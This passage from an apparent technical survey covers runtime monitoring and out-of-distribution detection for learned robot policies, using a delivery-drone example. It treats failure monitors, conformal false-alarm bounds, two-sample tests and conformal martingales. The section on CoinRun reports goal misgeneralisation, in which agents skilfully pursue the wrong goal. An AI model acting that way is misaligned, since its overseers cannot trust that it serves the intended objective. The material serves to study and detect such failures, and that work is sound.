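For every method, the researchers used the window length and type of threshold that worked best on these same tasks, so all the results may be a little high. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, STAC usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO. Both studies left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so neither tested the whole system.

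Even the best of these monitors would be hard to use on a delivery drone. If 5 in 100 flights would fail, a monitor with FIPER's average rates would catch 4 or 5 of them and interrupt 33 of the 95 that would have succeeded.

The FIPER tests covered policies trained for a single task. The FIPER paper leaves vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can perform many tasks, to future work, but says the method should carry over because it needs only embeddings and sampled actions. However, successful runs of one task may be a poor reference for another, so an unfamiliar instruction could raise the novelty score even if the robot can carry it out.

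### Novelty as a reason to ask for help

If novelty indicated that a policy was about to act wrongly, it would also be a good reason to ask an expert to take over. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, test this with a benchmark called YRC-Bench. It has 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and a simulated robot arm. A novice agent masters the training tasks alone, then faces different tasks in which an expert can take control at any step. Each step under the expert's control has a price:

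$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *R̄* is roughly the expert's average reward per step, and *α*, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the penalty for using the expert's help. At *α* = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert earns about zero reward. The benchmark averages performance over several values of *α*.

The engineers must choose the alarm threshold without access to the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a weaker novice on fewer tasks, use the original novice in place of the expert, and choose the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the original novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they could not create a suitable weak novice.

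None of the 23 methods was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a suitable fixed probability, was among the strong methods. Scores based on the novice's output, such as entropy and energy, significantly outperformed the novelty detector, Deep SVDD, in 10 environments. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The benchmark included no other novelty detector, so it provides little evidence about detectors based on nearest neighbours or prediction error.

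All of these methods fell well short of what was possible in the harder environments. Danesh and colleagues trained another system directly on the new tasks, with the expert present, to learn when to hand over control. Using this system's candidate strategies greatly improved results in 10 of the 19 environments, while choosing better thresholds for the existing scores barely helped in most environments. The main weakness was therefore the strategies themselves, because a single score with a threshold couldn't identify when to hand over control.

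### Skilful action towards the wrong goal

A policy can also fail without any loss of skill. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin, which is always at the far right of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin elsewhere and found that agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, whereas in a failure of capability it dies or gets stuck.

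Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask an expert for individual actions. They first had it ask when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. This helped, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, where it was confidently doing the wrong thing.

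Trinh and colleagues then tried novelty detection, using Deep SVDD on the game's images and on the agent's internal features. The feature version did better than action uncertainty, but only about as well as asking for help at random equally often. They found no link between the timing of the feature version's requests and the appearance of the coin. They suspect that the feature version and random asking both worked because they spread requests over the whole level, so the agent got some guidance before it had passed the coin.

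To see what was missing, the researchers trained two helpers on the altered levels, which would not be possible for a real system. The helper that received the game's images triggered help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received the agent's features triggered help more often without a visible coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and tended to do so near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features hardly represent the coin. During training, the agent could collect every reward without responding to the coin, so a score based on its features was unlikely to detect that the coin had moved.

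The images contained the information, but the novelty score for images did only slightly better than action uncertainty. The coin takes up very few pixels, so the change that determined whether the agent was right was tiny compared with ordinary variation in the background, the ground and the monsters. Similarly, if every landing pad in training was at the end of a street, the drone might learn to fly to the end of the street, then fly with perfect control past a pad halfway down it.

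If two goals earn the same reward throughout the training data, the data alone can't show which one the designers intended. At best, a detector could flag inputs where the two goals call for different actions and refer the choice to a person. Changing the training data may be more effective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it. But designers can use this fix only if they have already thought of moving the coin.

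### Should a monitor learn from errors directly?

If the goal is to catch errors, engineers could instead train a monitor on examples of them. They could record many flights, label the ones that went wrong and train a classifier to recognise the warning signs. The monitor could catch errors on familiar inputs, and could learn to ignore snow if snow never caused a problem.

Xu and colleagues reply that nobody can list the failures in advance. In a simple simulated task, putting a square on a peg, a single policy dropped the square early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, and placed it at several wrong angles. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Collecting examples also takes time. Xu and colleagues mention a project whose robot took roughly two hours to record the 2,000 or so runs it needed. That is manageable for a robot arm that can reset its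 own task, but not for a drone that would have to crash to produce an example.

An error predictor is also a learned model, with its own training distribution. If the drone encounters something that was in neither the policy's training data nor the predictor's, a low risk estimate from the predictor is no more trustworthy than the policy's command. A novelty score can at least indicate that the situation is outside both sets of data.

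This reply mostly doesn't undermine Guérin and colleagues' argument, which is about how to test monitors, not how to train them. Researchers can label the test runs even if they can't label every future situation. FIPER and FAIL-Detect, for example, trained their monitors only on successful runs but evaluated them by the failures they caught and the successes they interrupted.

Those tests can't measure performance on failures nobody thought to provoke. The researchers chose the crumpled towel, the resized blocks and the twisted rope, and could have trained an error predictor on any of them. The case for keeping a novelty score therefore rests partly on situations that no test has included.

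## What false-alarm rate can be guaranteed?

Engineers can limit how often a detector raises false alarms in conditions like those they have already recorded. The usual method is conformal inference, which works with any novelty score and requires no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. Conformal inference does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

### From a score to a p-value

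Suppose the drone's engineers have scores *s*₁, …, *s_n* from *n* normal inputs that they kept out of training. The conformal p-value of a new input *x* is:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A low p-value means that few normal inputs scored as high as the new one. If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, then *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The detector raises an alarm if *p* ≤ *α*, so this input triggers an alarm at *α* = 5% but not at *α* = 1%.

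The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. If the new input is normal, its score is then equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 possible ranks, so the probability that *p* ≤ *α* is at most *α*. The argument uses only ranks, so this limit holds for any detector, even one that scores images at random. The engineers only have to choose the scoring function without using the calibration inputs.

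The 1 in the numerator counts the new input, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). An alarm at the 1% level is therefore impossible with fewer than 99 calibration scores. With exactly 99, the detector raises an alarm only if the new score exceeds all of them. OOD-RL-Bench used the same rule, setting its threshold at the highest score on any held-out normal step. For exchangeable inputs, that rule has a false-alarm rate of 1/(*n* + 1), so adding calibration data makes the detector less sensitive.

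### An unlucky calibration set

The limit of 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the true false-alarm rate (FPR) varies from one set to another. If scores never tie, it follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

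With *n* = 99 and *α* = 1%, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds *r* is (1 − *r*)⁹⁹. About 37% of calibration sets therefore give a rate above 1%, and 5% give a rate above 3%. The relative spread of the rate across calibration sets is roughly 1/√(*nα*), so a lower *α* needs more calibration data to keep the same relative spread.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate each set gave on the remaining images, roughly 520,000. With *α* = 10%, the rates varied around 10% much as the formula predicts. The predicted standard deviation for sets of this size is 0.3 percentage points.

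Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values. A p-value estimates the share of normal inputs that score at least as high as the new one, and they replace this estimate with an upper confidence limit. They choose the limits so that all of them hold at once for at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and *δ* = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The engineers can then be 90% confident in the bound on the false-alarm rate at every threshold, but an input must score higher to raise an alarm.

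Engineers who need only one threshold can use a simpler rule and set it at the highest of 299 normal scores. This gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

### Many inputs and one calibration set

After a day's flying, the engineers might score thousands of recorded images to decide which to review. If their calibration set happens to contain too few high scores, every new image gets a p-value that is too low. The p-values are therefore dependent. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the size of the calibration set.

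This correlation is tiny, but its effect grows with the number of images. Suppose the engineers use 1,000 calibration images to test whether a batch of 3,000 images is normal. Fisher's method, a standard test, adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the p-values are independent. Here the sum has about four times the variance it would have if they were. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate then has a rate of about 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or higher.

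The engineers may care more about what share of the flagged images are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. At *α* = 1%, the detector flags about 99 normal images, so even if it also catches 80 unfamiliar ones, more than half of its alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share instead. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which

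$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the *k* images with the lowest p-values. Take ten images and *q* = 10%. If the lowest four p-values are 0.002, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.06, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The procedure flags the first three images, provided that no later p-value is within its own limit.

Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms stays at or below *q* even when the p-values share a calibration set, because their dependence is always positive. But the procedure may need a large calibration set. With 10,000 test images, *q* = 10% and 999 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which is within its limit only if *k* is at least 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 images or none. It also needs all the p-values before it can flag any image, so it is better suited to reviewing recordings than to making decisions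 during a flight.

This limit is also only an average. A 10% limit still allows 20% of alarms to be false on half of the days if none are false on the other half. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) adds that the guarantee fails if someone looks at the results and then changes *q*. The paper instead gives bounds on the actual share of false alarms that hold at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%.

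The p-values of normal inputs depend only on ranks, so Song and colleagues can simulate their joint distribution with random numbers. From many simulations, they find a curve that limits how many normal inputs fall below each threshold, and the number rarely exceeds the curve at any threshold. If the curve allows at most 12 normal images below some threshold and the engineers find 80 images there, at most 15% of those alarms are false. Because the curve covers every threshold, the engineers can choose one after seeing the results.

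Detecting a worn propeller requires a different p-value, because a speed can be ordinary in general but wrong for the command the drone has just received. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops p-values for this kind of novelty, which lies in the relationship between variables. It also proves a limit on the expected share of false alarms that holds with finite data.

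### Calibrating on whole flights

A low false-alarm rate per step can make a false alarm almost certain during a flight. At 1% per step, the probability of at least one false alarm in 500 independent steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%. At ten images a second, 500 steps take 50 seconds.

The engineers could divide the 1% equally among the steps, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each step would then need a p-value of 0.00002 or lower to raise an alarm, which is impossible with fewer than 49,999 calibration scores. The correction also tends to be too cautious when steps resemble one another. In tests on driving and robot navigation, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) found that the correction gave far looser bounds than a method that calibrated the combined result directly.

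It is usually better to treat each flight as a single data point. The engineers record the highest score in each of *n* normal flights:

$$M_i = \max_t s_{i,t}$$

They then use these maxima as the calibration scores. If flights are exchangeable, the probability of any false alarm during a new normal flight is at most *α*, however strongly the steps within a flight depend on one another. Agia calibrates STAC on whole trajectories for this reason, and the bound covers successful runs up to a set maximum length. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum, so that brief spikes affect the threshold less. However, a 1% limit now needs 99 normal flights instead of 99 images.

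A single threshold for the whole flight can also be insensitive during its easy parts. Suppose the drone's normal scores are about 1 ± 0.1 while cruising and 5 ± 0.5 while landing. A threshold high enough for landings, such as 6.5, would ignore a score of 3 in mid-flight, which is 20 standard deviations above normal. A time-varying band avoids this. The engineers use some of the flights to estimate the usual score *μ_t* and its spread *σ_t* at each step. For each remaining flight, they compute the largest deviation:

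$$D_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

If the conformal limit on *D* is 3, the threshold is 1.3 while cruising and 6.5 while landing. The false-alarm limit still applies to the whole flight, because each flight contributes only one number.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares such bands with thresholds set separately for each step, which have no guarantee for a whole run. The bands flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures, while the separate thresholds flagged 35% and caught 91%. The researchers had set *α* between 1% and 10%, so even the bands raised more false alarms than intended. Some of the successful runs had altered set-ups, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained the novelty score on the calibration runs, which probably made the thresholds too low. The real-robot tasks had only 10 calibration runs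 each, so no conformal p-value could be lower than 1/11, or about 9%.

Another approach accumulates evidence during the run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a system will stay within safe states. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most *α*, and the probability of an alarm by step *t* is at most *α* · *a*^(−(*K* − *t*)), where *K* is the maximum number of steps and *a* is a setting of at least 1. Higher values of *a* make early alarms rarer. With *α* = 5%, *a* = 1.01 and *K* = 500, the limit at step 400 is about 1.8%. An alarm is evidence that the safety argument has failed, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than whether an input is unfamiliar.

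### When new flights differ from the calibration flights

Flights are often not exchangeable. If the engineers record 100 calibration flights in one sunny week, those flights share the same weather, and a flight in November is not exchangeable with them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists other causes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior. Retraining the policy can also break exchangeability, because the new policy may take the drone to different places.

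The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on flights like the calibration flights, but not on unfamiliar flights that the policy would have handled correctly. False alarms on unfamiliar flights can be very common, as they were for some of the scores that Xu and colleagues tested in changed surroundings. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robot policies that follow written instructions, has the same limitation on tasks that were unavailable for calibration.

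Engineers can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the calibration inputs that most resemble current conditions. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for generative design, builds on p-values weighted this way. But the weights depend on how much more common each kind of input has become, which is hard to estimate for an unanticipated shift.

### Why missed detections have no such limit

No conformal result described here bounds the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses, because the calibration data contain only normal inputs. A detector that assigns random scores has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at *α* = 5%, but it misses at least 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Prashant and colleagues needed the extra assumption that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones for their detection guarantee.

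Fang, Li and colleagues ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any algorithm could overcome this problem. The algorithm receives only familiar examples and chooses a detector from an allowed family. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the family can achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

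If those pairs can be anything at all, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice. The reason is overlap. Suppose normal altitudes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres and abnormal ones from 80 to 180 metres, so that 20% of each lie between 80 and 100. If a share *π* of all readings is abnormal, the lowest possible error is:

$$\min\{0.2\,\pi,\ 0.2\,(1-\pi)\}$$

The best detector accepts altitudes between 80 and 100 metres when abnormal readings are rare, but rejects those altitudes when abnormal readings are common. The normal data are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which detector is better from normal data alone, however much we collect.

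Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and abnormal readings don't overlap. Abnormal readings might lie in narrow gaps between normal ones, and a family of models with limited flexibility can't fit every arrangement of gaps. Fang and colleagues prove this for families with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, under mild further conditions. Networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold.

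Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. More usefully, detection is learnable for images when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

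*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples depend on the distribution. Detection is still not always learnable if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, even with no restriction on the family of detectors. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

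Out-of-distribution detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every possible familiar one. A nearest-neighbour detector that accepts an input only if it lies within *τ* of a training example then never misses an unfamiliar input. Its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as training examples cover the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping distributions when either the familiar or the unfamiliar ones have sufficiently smooth densities.

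A guarantee against misses is possible only if engineers can justify the assumed minimum distance between safe and dangerous states, which is hard to specify for camera images. Engineers may also need a great deal of data, because the log must include examples near almost every state that normally occurs. Dividing each state variable's range into ten parts gives 1,000 cells for three variables and 100 million for the eight variables of LunarLander.

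### Choosing a threshold with and without examples of the threat

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compares ways of choosing a threshold for catching a classifier's errors. The researchers tested 24 monitors against nine threats each, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. They tuned each threshold on familiar images, either alone or with examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine. Familiar images alone are enough for tuning because the classifiers got some of them wrong, from about 7% on CIFAR-10 to 27% on CIFAR-100.

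Adding examples of only the threat in question worked best, and mixing in other threats made the results worse. If the threat was unknown, using familiar images alone worked better than adding the other threats. Those threats ranged from barely visible changes that caused errors to obvious distortions that the classifier handled well, so the scores of right and wrong answers spread out and the chosen threshold suited neither.

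The measure used for tuning also mattered. Tuning with the F1 score, a common choice, produced a threshold that rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments. For tuning on familiar images alone, the researchers recommend the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. This balanced the two better than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers, but it puts no limit on false alarms. Catching 80% of errors with 25% false alarms scores 0.77, while catching 50% with 5% false alarms scores only 0.69, even though a drone operator may well prefer it.

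Robotics researchers often avoid choosing a single false-alarm level. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages its results over *α* = 15%, 20% and 25%, on the grounds that no single level is best everywhere. A delivery company would have to choose one, and even the lowest of these would allow false alarms on about one normal flight in seven.

If the engineers have examples of a particular fault, they can use the conformal argument to limit missed faults instead of false alarms. Suppose they record 99 flights with worn propellers and set the threshold at the lowest of the 99 maximum scores. If a new flight with the same fault is exchangeable with those 99, the detector misses it with probability at most 1%. But this limit applies only to propellers that wear in the same way, and the threshold may be so low that most normal flights exceed it too.

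## How can a shift be detected from many inputs together?

Some shifts are too small to detect from any single input, whatever the threshold. Suppose the drone's novelty score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal images, and a film of dust on the lens raises every score by 0.2. A random dusty image then scores higher than a random clean one only 55.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A threshold that flags 5% of clean images flags 7.4% of dusty ones, so a single alarm is almost no evidence of dust.

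Averaging helps because the random variation partly cancels and the shift doesn't. The mean of 400 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the dust raises the mean by four standard errors. A test on this mean with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the dust 99% of the time. Smaller shifts need many more images. For example, if the dust raised the scores by only 0.1, it would take 1,600 images to reach four standard errors.

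The typicality test uses the same idea when it averages log-likelihoods over a group of images. But the mean can stay the same while the distribution changes, for example if half of the scores rise and the other half fall by the same amount.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks for any difference between two distributions. The engineers take a sample of normal inputs and a sample of recent ones, and start from the null hypothesis that both came from the same distribution. In the procedure described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the engineers choose a false-alarm rate *α*, reduce the differences between the samples to one number, and compute the probability *p* of a number at least that large under the null hypothesis. They reject the hypothesis if *p* is below *α*. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

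The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one coordinate at a time, such as brightness. For every level *z*, it compares the share of each sample that lies at or below *z*, and it uses the largest gap:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_P(z) - F_Q(z)|$$

If 60% of normal images but only 35% of recent ones fall below some brightness, the gap at that brightness is 0.25. With 100 images in each sample, a gap of about 0.19 is enough for an alarm at *α* = 5%. If the engineers test ten coordinates, the Bonferroni correction requires *p* < 0.5% for each, and a gap of 0.25 is barely enough. Testing coordinates separately also misses changes in how they vary together. For example, speed and tilt could each keep their usual distribution but no longer rise and fall at the same time.

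Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the coordinates at once. It uses a kernel *k*, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

Here *X* and *X′* are independent normal inputs, and *Y* and *Y′* are independent recent ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but 0.5 between the groups, the squared discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), MMD with a Gaussian kernel is a true distance between distributions, so it is zero only if they are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a certain class. To get a p-value,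 the engineers pool the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the original split did.

They could also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. They label normal images 0 and recent images 1, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 100 held-out images, 59 correct answers are enough for an alarm at *α* = 5%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the formula gives a power of 64% with 100 held-out images and 99% with 400. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training images, which leaves fewer for the test. This method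 also lets the engineers see which images the classifier most confidently identified as recent.

### How many images does it take?

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the images it targeted. They gave each test between 10 and 10,000 of the resulting images, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

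They also tried different representations of the images, including raw pixels, principal components, the codes of trained and untrained autoencoders, and the softmax outputs of an ordinary classifier trained on the normal data. The softmax outputs worked best overall, with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class's probability. The table shows the share of shifts that this method detected.

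| Size of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Large | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The classifier trained to tell the samples apart detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images, but 67% with 10,000. MMD did best with an untrained autoencoder, detecting 43% of shifts with 100 images. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because the computing resources it needs grow quickly with sample size.

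Softmax outputs performed best even though they are often poor novelty scores for single images. A score for one image assumes that unfamiliar images get lower top probabilities, whereas the batch test responds to any change in the distribution of the outputs, including a rise in confidence. For a policy, the natural counterpart is the distribution of its commands. But a week of deliveries in a district with many left turns would also change that distribution, even if nothing were wrong.

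### Is the shift harmful?

With enough data, a two-sample test can detect differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They also trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Two-sample tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall.

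To check whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the images that the two-sample classifier most confidently identifies as new, and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. For the drone, a pilot would have to judge the right command for a few dozen unusual images.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test whether a shift is harmful without using labels. Their method, the Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on the recent batch. Agreement takes priority, because disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. If the new classifiers can easily do both, the training data don't determine the answers on the new inputs, so there is little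 reason to trust the deployed model there.

The classifiers can disagree even on normal data, so the researchers repeat the procedure on 100 normal batches of the same size and raise an alarm if disagreement is higher on the recent batch than on 95% of the normal ones. A variant uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate. With only ten inputs, this variant detected a shift between hospitals' tissue slides 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best other method. The corresponding rates were 45% and 15% on heart-disease records, and 35% and 33% on a new collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs.

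In principle, this approach could expose the CoinRun agent's mistake, because a second policy could copy the agent on every training level and still turn towards a coin that had moved. However, Ginsberg and colleagues tested only classifiers, and the method requires extra training for every batch. Disagreement also isn't proof of error, because the deployed model may be right.

### Tracking the error rate

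Repeating an ordinary test on each day's data from a deployed drone makes false alarms accumulate, just as they do over the steps of a flight. Retesting a growing sample has a similar problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as a sample grew to 1,000 observations. The bound failed about 10% of the time at any one sample size, as intended, but the probability that it had failed at least once soon rose well above 10%. The engineers could divide the permitted error among the tests, but each test would then have less power to detect a shift. If the total permitted error is 5% and each test uses half of what remains, the tenth test must use a significance level of about 0.005%.

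Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every time at once with a chosen probability. They monitor the model's loss, such as its error rate, and raise an alarm when:

$$\hat{L}_t > \hat{U} + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

*L̂_t* is a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, *Û* is an upper bound on the loss under normal conditions, and *ε*_tol is the increase the engineers will tolerate. If the normal error rate is at most 12.5% and they tolerate 5 points more, the alarm sounds once they can be confident that the average loss exceeds 17.5%. When the researchers corrupted handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it looks to a person like the mildest change.

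The average since deployment can hide a recent problem. Suppose the drone makes 10,000 decisions with a 10% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 6,000 decisions to reach 17.5%. Starting a fresh test at each time step avoids this, but it replaces the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a minimum average time between false alarms. With the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the detection delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

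This kind of monitoring needs the right answers, at least after a delay. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because the method only tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. Across thousands of artificial shifts in tabular data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data from different US states and years, the threshold method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false.

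Its limit on false alarms holds only if the second model doesn't wrongly flag a larger share of inputs after the shift than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests. But nobody can check this assumption in flight without labels, and the second model may be unreliable on the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average loss so far has risen too far above normal.

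### Betting that the data have changed

A conformal test martingale monitors the input distribution for shifts. Each new input gets a conformal p-value, computed here by comparing it with all the inputs so far. If the inputs are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be low. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. The average factor is 1 when the p-values are uniform, so the gambler can't expect to profit from normal data. By Ville's inequality, the wealth *S_n* seldom becomes large by luck:

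$$P(\exists n : S_n \ge c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% probability of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. If a fault made every p-value 0.1, the wealth would pass 100 after 14 inputs.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested such martingales on models that predicted the quality of white wines and then received red ones. With a threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm was between 55 and 720 red wines when the score used the model's prediction errors. The fastest alarm, after 29 red wines, came from a score that ignored quality and measured only the distance to the nearest training example.

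Podkopaev and Ramdas criticise martingales for this reason. In their simulations, the wealth behaved similarly during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, even when the score reflected prediction errors. The wealth can also stop growing once the new data no longer produce unusual p-values. If the shift is already present when monitoring starts and there are no earlier data for comparison, the martingale can't detect it.

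Long normal periods are also a problem, because the gambler gradually loses wealth and has to win it back after a change. Vovk and colleagues therefore also measure how much the wealth has grown since its lowest point, much as a cumulative sum does within an episode. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of a standard martingale can grow in proportion to the time *T* before the change. Their version starts a new bet at every step and gives later bets less weight. For late changes, its delay approaches ln *T* / *D*_KL, where *D*_KL is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. If the drone's scores are Gaussian, the dust produces a divergence of 0.02, so the delay after 10,000 normal images would be roughly 460 images.

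*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid alarms on harmless shifts. One martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system learns which inputs have become more common. It then gives similar calibration examples more weight in the p-values of a second martingale, which monitors prediction errors. If the reweighting accounts for the change, the second martingale stays low. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data. If only the second rises, the right answers for familiar inputs have probably changed.

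In a test with brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard martingale soon raised an alarm over a very mild change, while WATCH raised one only when the corruption was severe. On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. Unlike a WATCH alarm, however, an alarm from their test is direct evidence that the loss has risen by more than the tolerance.

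### When the inputs come from one drone

The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted a condition required for its guarantee. The condition is that a new observation can depend on which values came before, but not on their order. A drone's observations violate this condition because each image depends mainly on the previous one.

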